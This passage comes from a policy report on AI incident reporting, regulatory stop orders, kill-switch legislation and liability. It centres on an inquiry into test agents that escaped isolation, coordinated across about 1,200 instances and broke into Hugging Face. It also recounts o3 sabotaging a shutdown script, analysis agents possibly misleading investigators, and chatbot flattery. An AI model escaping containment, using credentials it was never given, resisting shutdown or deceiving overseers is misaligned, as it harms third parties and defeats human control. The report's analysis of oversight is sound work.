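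Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. No incident-reporting law required OpenAI to give them access. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but spent six over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

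They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the research model. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, although early accounts said the aim was to steal the answers. Agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

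The most useful finding for technical control work is that some agents cooperated by taking on risky experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. An engineer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a thousand of them can do together. A short statement on California's reporting form would be unlikely to reveal this cooperation.

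The inquiry had serious limits, most of which the researchers set out themselves. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been getting round their restrictions since May and continued until 19 July. It also excluded the adequacy of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its response. The researchers could not query the research model to test whether it would do the same again or something worse. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it cut some details of how that model had been trained. The researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they marked in the text.

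There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had deliberately misled them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed.

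Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what they saw. They quote Greenblatt, who wrote that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they received much fuller data. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a substantially different account without knowing what was missing, even though they do not appear to have been lenient toward the company.

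After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can demand records without the airline's consent. METR wants investigations of AI incidents to work more like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR proposes that companies track such cases systematically, and that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

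OpenAI's investigation covered some of what the outsiders could not. It found that the company's system for monitoring agents' chains of thought had not been running on these tests. If it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An investigation should produce corrections like these, but no outsider has checked how well they work.

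### What US crash reporting does differently

The United States has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since June 2021, under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The order originally covered any crash on a public road in which an automated driving system had been in use in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist. They reported other crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

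This trigger is far easier to apply than California's deception category. An employee can tell whether an air bag went off without deciding what the software intended or whether the crash reveals a catastrophic risk. NHTSA works that out afterwards. The order also applies to test vehicles on public roads, so a manufacturer is not exempt from reporting a crash just because the car is not yet for sale.

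In the first ten months or so, companies reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, 108 of them without injuries. They also reported 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises. Tesla accounted for 273 of these. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank companies, because it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that another manufacturer might have missed. AI incident reports would have the same bias. A developer that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than a careless one, so it may look less safe.

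Waymo's cars had a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Any one collision could have been put down to bad luck, but together they suggested a common fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024, and Waymo corrected the software and formally recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025.

A reporting duty can still fail if the company leaves out important facts. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The agency found out, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty. In that case there was video of the crash and an injured woman who could describe it, whereas an AI developer may hold the only record of what its agents did.

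NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, extending the one-day deadline to five days and no longer requiring reports of minor crashes with less than $1,000 in property damage. An agency can safely raise a reporting threshold once it has seen several years of minor reports and knows which kinds were not useful. AI regulators don't have that experience yet, which is a reason to start by requiring reports of a wider range of incidents.

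### Near misses and the cost of too many reports

Arnold and Llerena propose widening the reporting duty in three ways. Developers would report some events before any harm occurred, the rules would cover models that only the developer uses, and an agency could adjust the definitions without a new statute. An event would trigger a report if it was likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or exposed a safety or security failure.

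That is a sensible aim but a poor legal test. They criticise "deception" for being hard to prove, but "unexpected" is not much easier, because a company could claim that it had always expected its agents to try something like this. A list of observable events would work better. For example, a developer might have to report whenever an agent reaches the internet from a test that should have no access, uses credentials that nobody gave it, or alters the records its monitors rely on.

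Under such a list and New York's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have owed a report by about the end of May, when a team noticed agents with unauthorised internet access. It would probably have owed another at the end of June, when staff traced an alert to the tests and found the message board. Both reports would have been due before the break-in on 11 July. Filing them on time would have depended on the employees who noticed these events recognising them as reportable and telling whoever files the reports. That is more likely with a concrete list than with a definition based on catastrophic risk.

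The usual objection to a wide reporting duty is that the authority would receive too many trivial reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 an agent tries to reach a forbidden address and the sandbox blocks it. That makes 1,000 events a day. If an official spent an hour on each, the authority would need 125 full-time officials for this company alone, and a report of a real escape might go unread among the reports of failed attempts.

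The objection is a good reason not to require a separate report for every blocked attempt. The developer could send a monthly count with a few examples, and save individual reports for cases where an agent got past a control. A sudden rise in blocked attempts would still be worth knowing about. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour periodic reports for most events, with names removed and cases grouped where possible. For urgent cases, they suggest a brief notice first and the details later, so engineers can concentrate on stopping the agents.

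They would allow slower reporting even for events like the Hugging Face breach. That seems wrong for an attack on someone outside the developer's company. Hugging Face had to announce the breach while the agents were still running, without knowing whose they were. The developer should have to warn the target at once, even if the regulator can wait a month for a full explanation.

Reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, and this problem is harder to avoid. A developer that runs fewer tests or keeps fewer logs will find fewer incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid the reporting duty by assessing less. A developer that volunteers information may also be worse off for doing so. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion although California did not require a report, and by November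 the state's attorney general was suing the company over the breach.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. To encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for near misses that a developer reports promptly and in full. The protection should not cover harm to others, or a developer could escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it.

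New York is better placed than California to make such changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts New York's grant of rulemaking power with California's reliance on recommendations to its legislature. California's Department of Technology must review three definitions in SB 53 every year, but these concern which models and companies the law covers and do not include "critical safety incident."

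Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until they have read the first report. The incident-reporting section of SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review what developers send, but does not authorise it to demand logs, question staff or examine a model. If OpenAI had sent the office a three-line notice in May about agents with internet access, the office could have asked for more information, but OpenAI could have declined to provide it.

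## Orders to correct, suspend or withdraw a system

Some authorities, unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, can make a company answer questions and stop what it is doing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has taken driverless cars off the road, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to force a general-purpose AI model off its market.

### How an order works

To issue an order, an authority needs legal grounds, such as a breach of the rules or a danger to the public, and evidence for them. If the law requires proof of a defect, officials may have to wait until several people are hurt, but if they can act on suspicion, they will sometimes shut down a safe product. Grading the orders by severity eases this problem because officials with weak evidence can start with a mild order.

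| Order | Hiring screener | Driverless fleet | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Results for men and women | Crash video and logs | Test results and containment plans |
| Correction | Retrain it and compare again | Update the software | Repair a safeguard |
| Restriction | A person reads every rejected application | Fewer cars, or no freeways | Approved customers only |
| Suspension | No use until the vendor shows a fix | No driverless rides until then | Offline until then |
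| Withdrawal | Off the market | Permit revoked | Off the market, though downloaded copies remain |

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a national authority will have to evaluate an AI system that screens job applicants if it has good reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority will give the vendor at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the vendor does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. The authority can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The vendor normally gets a hearing before the authority issues an order, and can challenge the order in court.

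Such an order should work well against a discriminatory screener. The employer can go back to reading applications, and the authority can check the correction by comparing the results for men and women again.

### Cruise and Waymo in California

A company needs permission from two state agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The DMV decides whether the cars may use the roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The federal agency NHTSA issues no such permits, but it can make a manufacturer fix a safety defect nationwide.

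One of the two state agencies can let a company expand while the other asks it to cut back. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in an accident. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended before the dragging, and the department did not get the full recording until 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Later,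 a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging.

Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. It never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

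The DMV's second reason would also be useful against a frontier developer. An authority may need months to prove that a model is dangerous, but much less time to show that the company left out the worst part of an incident.

Waymo received a milder order three years later. In November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get round highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, starting on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

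Waymo told Paoletto that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV could therefore act on near misses, which the EU's AI Act does not require companies to report. It also restricted both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo could not continue the same driving as a test.

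The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

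### Recalls by software update

After its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, Waymo tried to fix the fault, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court. In practice, manufacturers nearly always recall the cars without being ordered to.

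A recall for a software defect may not require taking vehicles to a garage. A fault in shared software can cause the same accident many times, but a single update can correct every car. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January, a month before it announced the recall of 444 vehicles.

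Checking whether a correction worked is harder. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update its driver-assistance system so that drivers had to pay more attention. Four months later NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing. Waymo's November incidents also suggest that its earlier corrections were not enough. By the end of that month the company had issued two more safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

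Waymo's cars drive on public roads, where other people can film them, and that is how the DMV learned that the problem had returned. By contrast, when an AI developer promises to repair a sandbox, only its own staff can see the repair.

### The June order against Anthropic

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 had few of the features that made the DMV's orders workable. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its ban on foreign nationals also covered those employed by Anthropic.

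The government did not publish the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

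The two sides also disputed the evidence. The administration's side said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Neither the order nor a standard of proof was public, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

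Public access to Fable returned on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to help develop a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The think tank CEPA argues that the sudden shutdown hurt cyber defenders, the people it was supposed to protect.

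*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies. That is a fair criticism of the government's methods, but this order was written as a restriction. It became a shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A government that wants to use milder orders must therefore first make sure that developers can carry them out.

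### The EU AI Office's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then request that the developer make corrections, take safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

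These requests are in effect orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, far above California's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information or for refusing access for an evaluation. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

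The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the intrusion at Hugging Face has become an early test of them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. It also asked whether the break-ins had affected EU-based organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc reported a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. No formal proceedings had begun, and both companies can still argue that the Act does not cover research.

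If the Commission goes ahead, its power to request safety measures may be more useful than its power to remove a model. OpenAI's containment failed during tests, so withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from European customers would not fix the containment. A requirement to isolate hacking tests from the internet would at least address the cause. But the Act provides for evaluations of the model and may not let evaluators insist on inspecting the network around it. The Commission may therefore have to rely on the company's answers to its questions, with the threat of a fine if they are false.

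### What an order can do about loss of control

Even a quick order may come too late to stop an escape. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage inside Hugging Face in three days.

An order also works only if the developer can still stop the system. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through a set of maths problems. The model still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. That script was on the computer the model was using, so this is weak evidence about a real emergency, in which engineers could cut off the servers that run the model. They could do this without the model's cooperation, provided it had not taken control of those servers or copied itself elsewhere. No one has reported that the July agents did either.

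The developer must also be willing to obey. Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw Fable but complied within hours of receiving a legal order. A company that expected its competitors to overtake it during a long shutdown might resist more strongly, and a company abroad might ignore an order.

Published weights limit these orders more severely, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. An authority could order websites to remove the files and large cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would make the model less convenient to use, but anyone with a copy and enough chips could keep running it. The newsletter writer adakonig points out in *The Wrong Lever* that the June order could work only because a company controlled access to the models. Strict orders against hosted models might also push some users towards open ones, which would leave authorities with less control.

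Withdrawal from the market does not end internal use either. A developer that received an EU withdrawal order could keep running the model in California, where it might write code for its successor or attack practice targets in a test. The developer could even give the model more work, using the servers that had been answering customers. The June order went slightly further by naming Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not bar American staff from using the models. To address loss of control, an order has to specify what the developer itself must stop doing with the model.

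### Proposals for a compulsory off switch

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams advised developers to plan how they would pull back a model already in use, much as companies plan for a cyberattack. A developer might block certain users, limit how often they can query the model, disable a feature, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down. It would decide in advance what would trigger each step and who had authority to take it. It would also warn customers in their contracts that it might take these steps, because a developer will hesitate to cut off customers who have no alternative. They wrote that the plan would not work for open models, whose developers cannot control access.

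The same term appears in a bill that the US representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that offer others a hosted system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not cover a developer that only published a model's weights.

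The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", a term that includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

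The bill's trigger is both too broad and too narrow. A loss-of-control scenario exists whenever a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm it causes. Read literally, that could include a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might exclude the intrusion at Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the sponsors could answer that an attack on another company's servers does not qualify. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that the intrusion happened during "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have such an escape in mind.

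Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism for superintelligent models. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, which any one senator can deny, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul objected that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. California may act sooner, since the recommendations Governor Newsom published in November include emergency shutdown powers for the state.

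Other critics worry about the switch itself. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have not made clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off, or when that would be justified. The House bill names the official who decides, but its trigger is too vague to settle when a shutdown would be justified. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would be dangerous. One plausible danger is that an attacker could take it over and turn off systems that hospitals or power companies need. The House bill directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests moving the affected users to a backup or an earlier version.

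Companies already sell narrower switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. This should work against an agent that uses only the access its operator gave it, but it would be less reliable against agents like those in July, which used other people's credentials. The article also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would not run without valid authorisation. Such chips could in principle also stop a stolen or published model, but not one running on chips without the mechanism, including those already in use.

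A shutdown procedure that has never been tested may fail when it is needed. The House bill requires officials to verify a shutdown after an emergency order, but it does not require companies to rehearse one beforehand. A yearly drill could require a developer to halt a large group of its own agents while an inspector timed it, which would show whether the company could find every running copy. The drill could also include unreleased models.

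## Liability for harm

A stop order may prevent further accidents, but it does not compensate people who have already been hurt. They usually have to sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit is supposed to make companies careful in advance. Liability for carelessness also covers more of a company's internal activity than most licences do, because it can apply whether or not the company has released the model. A developer that carelessly lets an agent escape from a test can owe compensation to a stranger harmed as a result, just as a factory owner can after a boiler explosion.

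### The four parts of a claim

In the United States, and in similar terms in many other countries, someone who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means the defendant had to take care to protect people like the claimant. People generally have to avoid injuring others by their own conduct, but they have a much weaker duty to protect them from someone else's crimes. Chatbots blur this distinction. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker if a court treats ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own conduct than if it treats OpenAI as a bystander to the crime. Duty is less of a problem when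 an escaped agent causes the harm, since no human criminal stands between the developer and the victim.

A defendant breaches its duty by taking less than reasonable care. Courts often consult an industry's customs and standards to decide what was reasonable, and Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards for AI can therefore carry legal force. But following custom is not always enough, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case they cite, a US court faulted the owner of tugboats that had lost their cargo because they carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

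To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was of a foreseeable kind. A rejected applicant may struggle to show that an unbiased screener would have picked her. If an agent wipes a company's database, the model's developer, the vendor that gave the agent its tools and the employee who set its permissions can blame one another. The developer may also hold the only records of why the agent did it.

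Finally, the harm must be a kind the law compensates. Courts compensate injuries and property damage more readily than purely financial losses, and they rarely award anything for a danger that never caused harm.

### How much care is enough

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, expressed the comparison as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose and sunk. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden (cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected harm.

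Suppose a $2 million monitoring system would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%:

- Expected harm without it: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year
- Expected harm with it: 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million a year
- Harm prevented: $5 million a year

The system costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so omitting it is negligent. Spending another $2 million to cut the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so the developer would not have to do it.

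Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that the probability of harm would be hard to decide in a case about a catastrophe. If the developer's experts persuaded the court that the system cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, and the developer could lawfully leave it out. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten. A court can more reliably estimate the chance that an agent will get out of a particular sandbox, especially if agents have already done so.

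### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage. The table continues the example, assuming that courts make no mistakes and that the company can pay in full.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including harm to others | $10 million | $7 million |
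| To the company, under negligence | $10 million | $2 million |
| To the company, under strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |

Either rule gives the company a reason to buy the system, but the rules differ in who bears the remaining $5 million of risk. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that who bears this risk affects how much dangerous work a company does, even when everyone is careful. If a series of hacking tests is worth $4 million a year to the developer, a negligence rule leaves it $2 million ahead after it has paid for monitoring, so it runs the tests. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $3 million, so it would cancel the tests or find a safer way to run them.

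It also relieves the claimant of having to identify the precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the company's sandbox. The main objection is that the developer alone would pay for accidents, even though some dangerous tests benefit everyone. For example, measuring a model's hacking ability may give hospitals and banks a useful warning. This shared benefit is a good reason to subsidise such tests, but it does little to justify making the victims of hacking bear the cost of accidents.

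US courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A claimant could argue that running highly capable agents with their safeguards off is another such activity. But courts also consider whether reasonable care could remove the danger, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If they are right, negligence would be easier to prove and the case for strict liability would be weaker.

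### The EU's rules on defective products

The new EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may consider a system's ability to keep learning after its sale, and makers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

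Few patients could prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive helps them get evidence. Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets.

The court must also presume that the pump was defective in any of three situations:

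- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The pump broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- The pump obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules will be less useful for a while because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

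The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim, or a woman whom a hiring screener wrongly rejected, because discrimination alone does not count. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Makers are also not liable for a product that they neither placed on the EU market nor put into service there, which would exclude most models that a US company only tests.

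In most member states, a maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a developer whose model turned out to have a hidden objective could point to auditors' poor results in finding such objectives.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the makers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI system did. Both the rejected applicant and Hugging Face could in principle have used it. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so such claimants depend on national law, although EU discrimination law already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

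### When the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A developer therefore may not argue that it did nothing wrong because the agent decided to attack.

The law creates no new right to sue. A developer can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that others were at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. If an agent does something that surprises its own engineers, the last argument may give the developer much of the protection that the forbidden argument would have. But each publicized incident weakens it, and since July 2026 no frontier developer can plausibly claim that an escape from a hacking test is unforeseeable.

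The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues call its liability rules "ambitious" because they would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. By that description, a third party like Hugging Face would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would be liable whether or not it had released the model. The rule suits loss-of-control cases better than any law now in force.

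The final text needs to settle whether someone harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot counts as a third party. It also needs to settle whether "unintended" includes every use that a developer prohibits. If it does, the developer would pay when a criminal tricked its model into an attack. That rule might still be defensible, but it would be far more expensive.

### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits over chatbots are testing whether existing US law covers AI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had close business ties with the company. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

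Product liability can spare a claimant from proving carelessness, so it matters whether an app counts as a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product liability claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

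The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Conway declined to accept this so early in the case. Futurism quotes her as writing that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Conway's ruling only allowed the case to continue, and at that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's view of products and speech.

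Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had taken his own life after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design and failure to warn users, each under both strict product liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the negligence claims can survive. If it decides that ChatGPT is a product, and the Raines show that its design caused the death, California law can require OpenAI to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This test resembles Hand's comparison, but with the burden of proof on the company.

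The family alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If so, OpenAI had already paid much of the cost of developing the precaution, although blocking such conversations could also cut off people who need to talk.

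Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI blamed a teenager's suicide on misuse, pointing to terms of use that require parental consent for teenagers and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. But a maker is usually responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and OpenAI could easily foresee that a teenager would ignore the terms of use. The company has a better argument about causation, because a court will have to separate ChatGPT's influence from everything else in the boy's life.

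No court had settled these questions by December 2026. In February, a judge coordinated the Raines' suit with others (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), and by December the group had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A federal judge declined to pause a separate wrongful-death case while the state cases went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general brought coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' recent claims against Meta.

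These cases concern ordinary harm, but the precautions at issue overlap with technical work on control. The states allege that ChatGPT feigns agreeableness and compassion, and training for human approval is known to produce flattery. A developer that learned to train this behavior out of a chatbot might also learn something about making an agent behave as intended when nobody is checking.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

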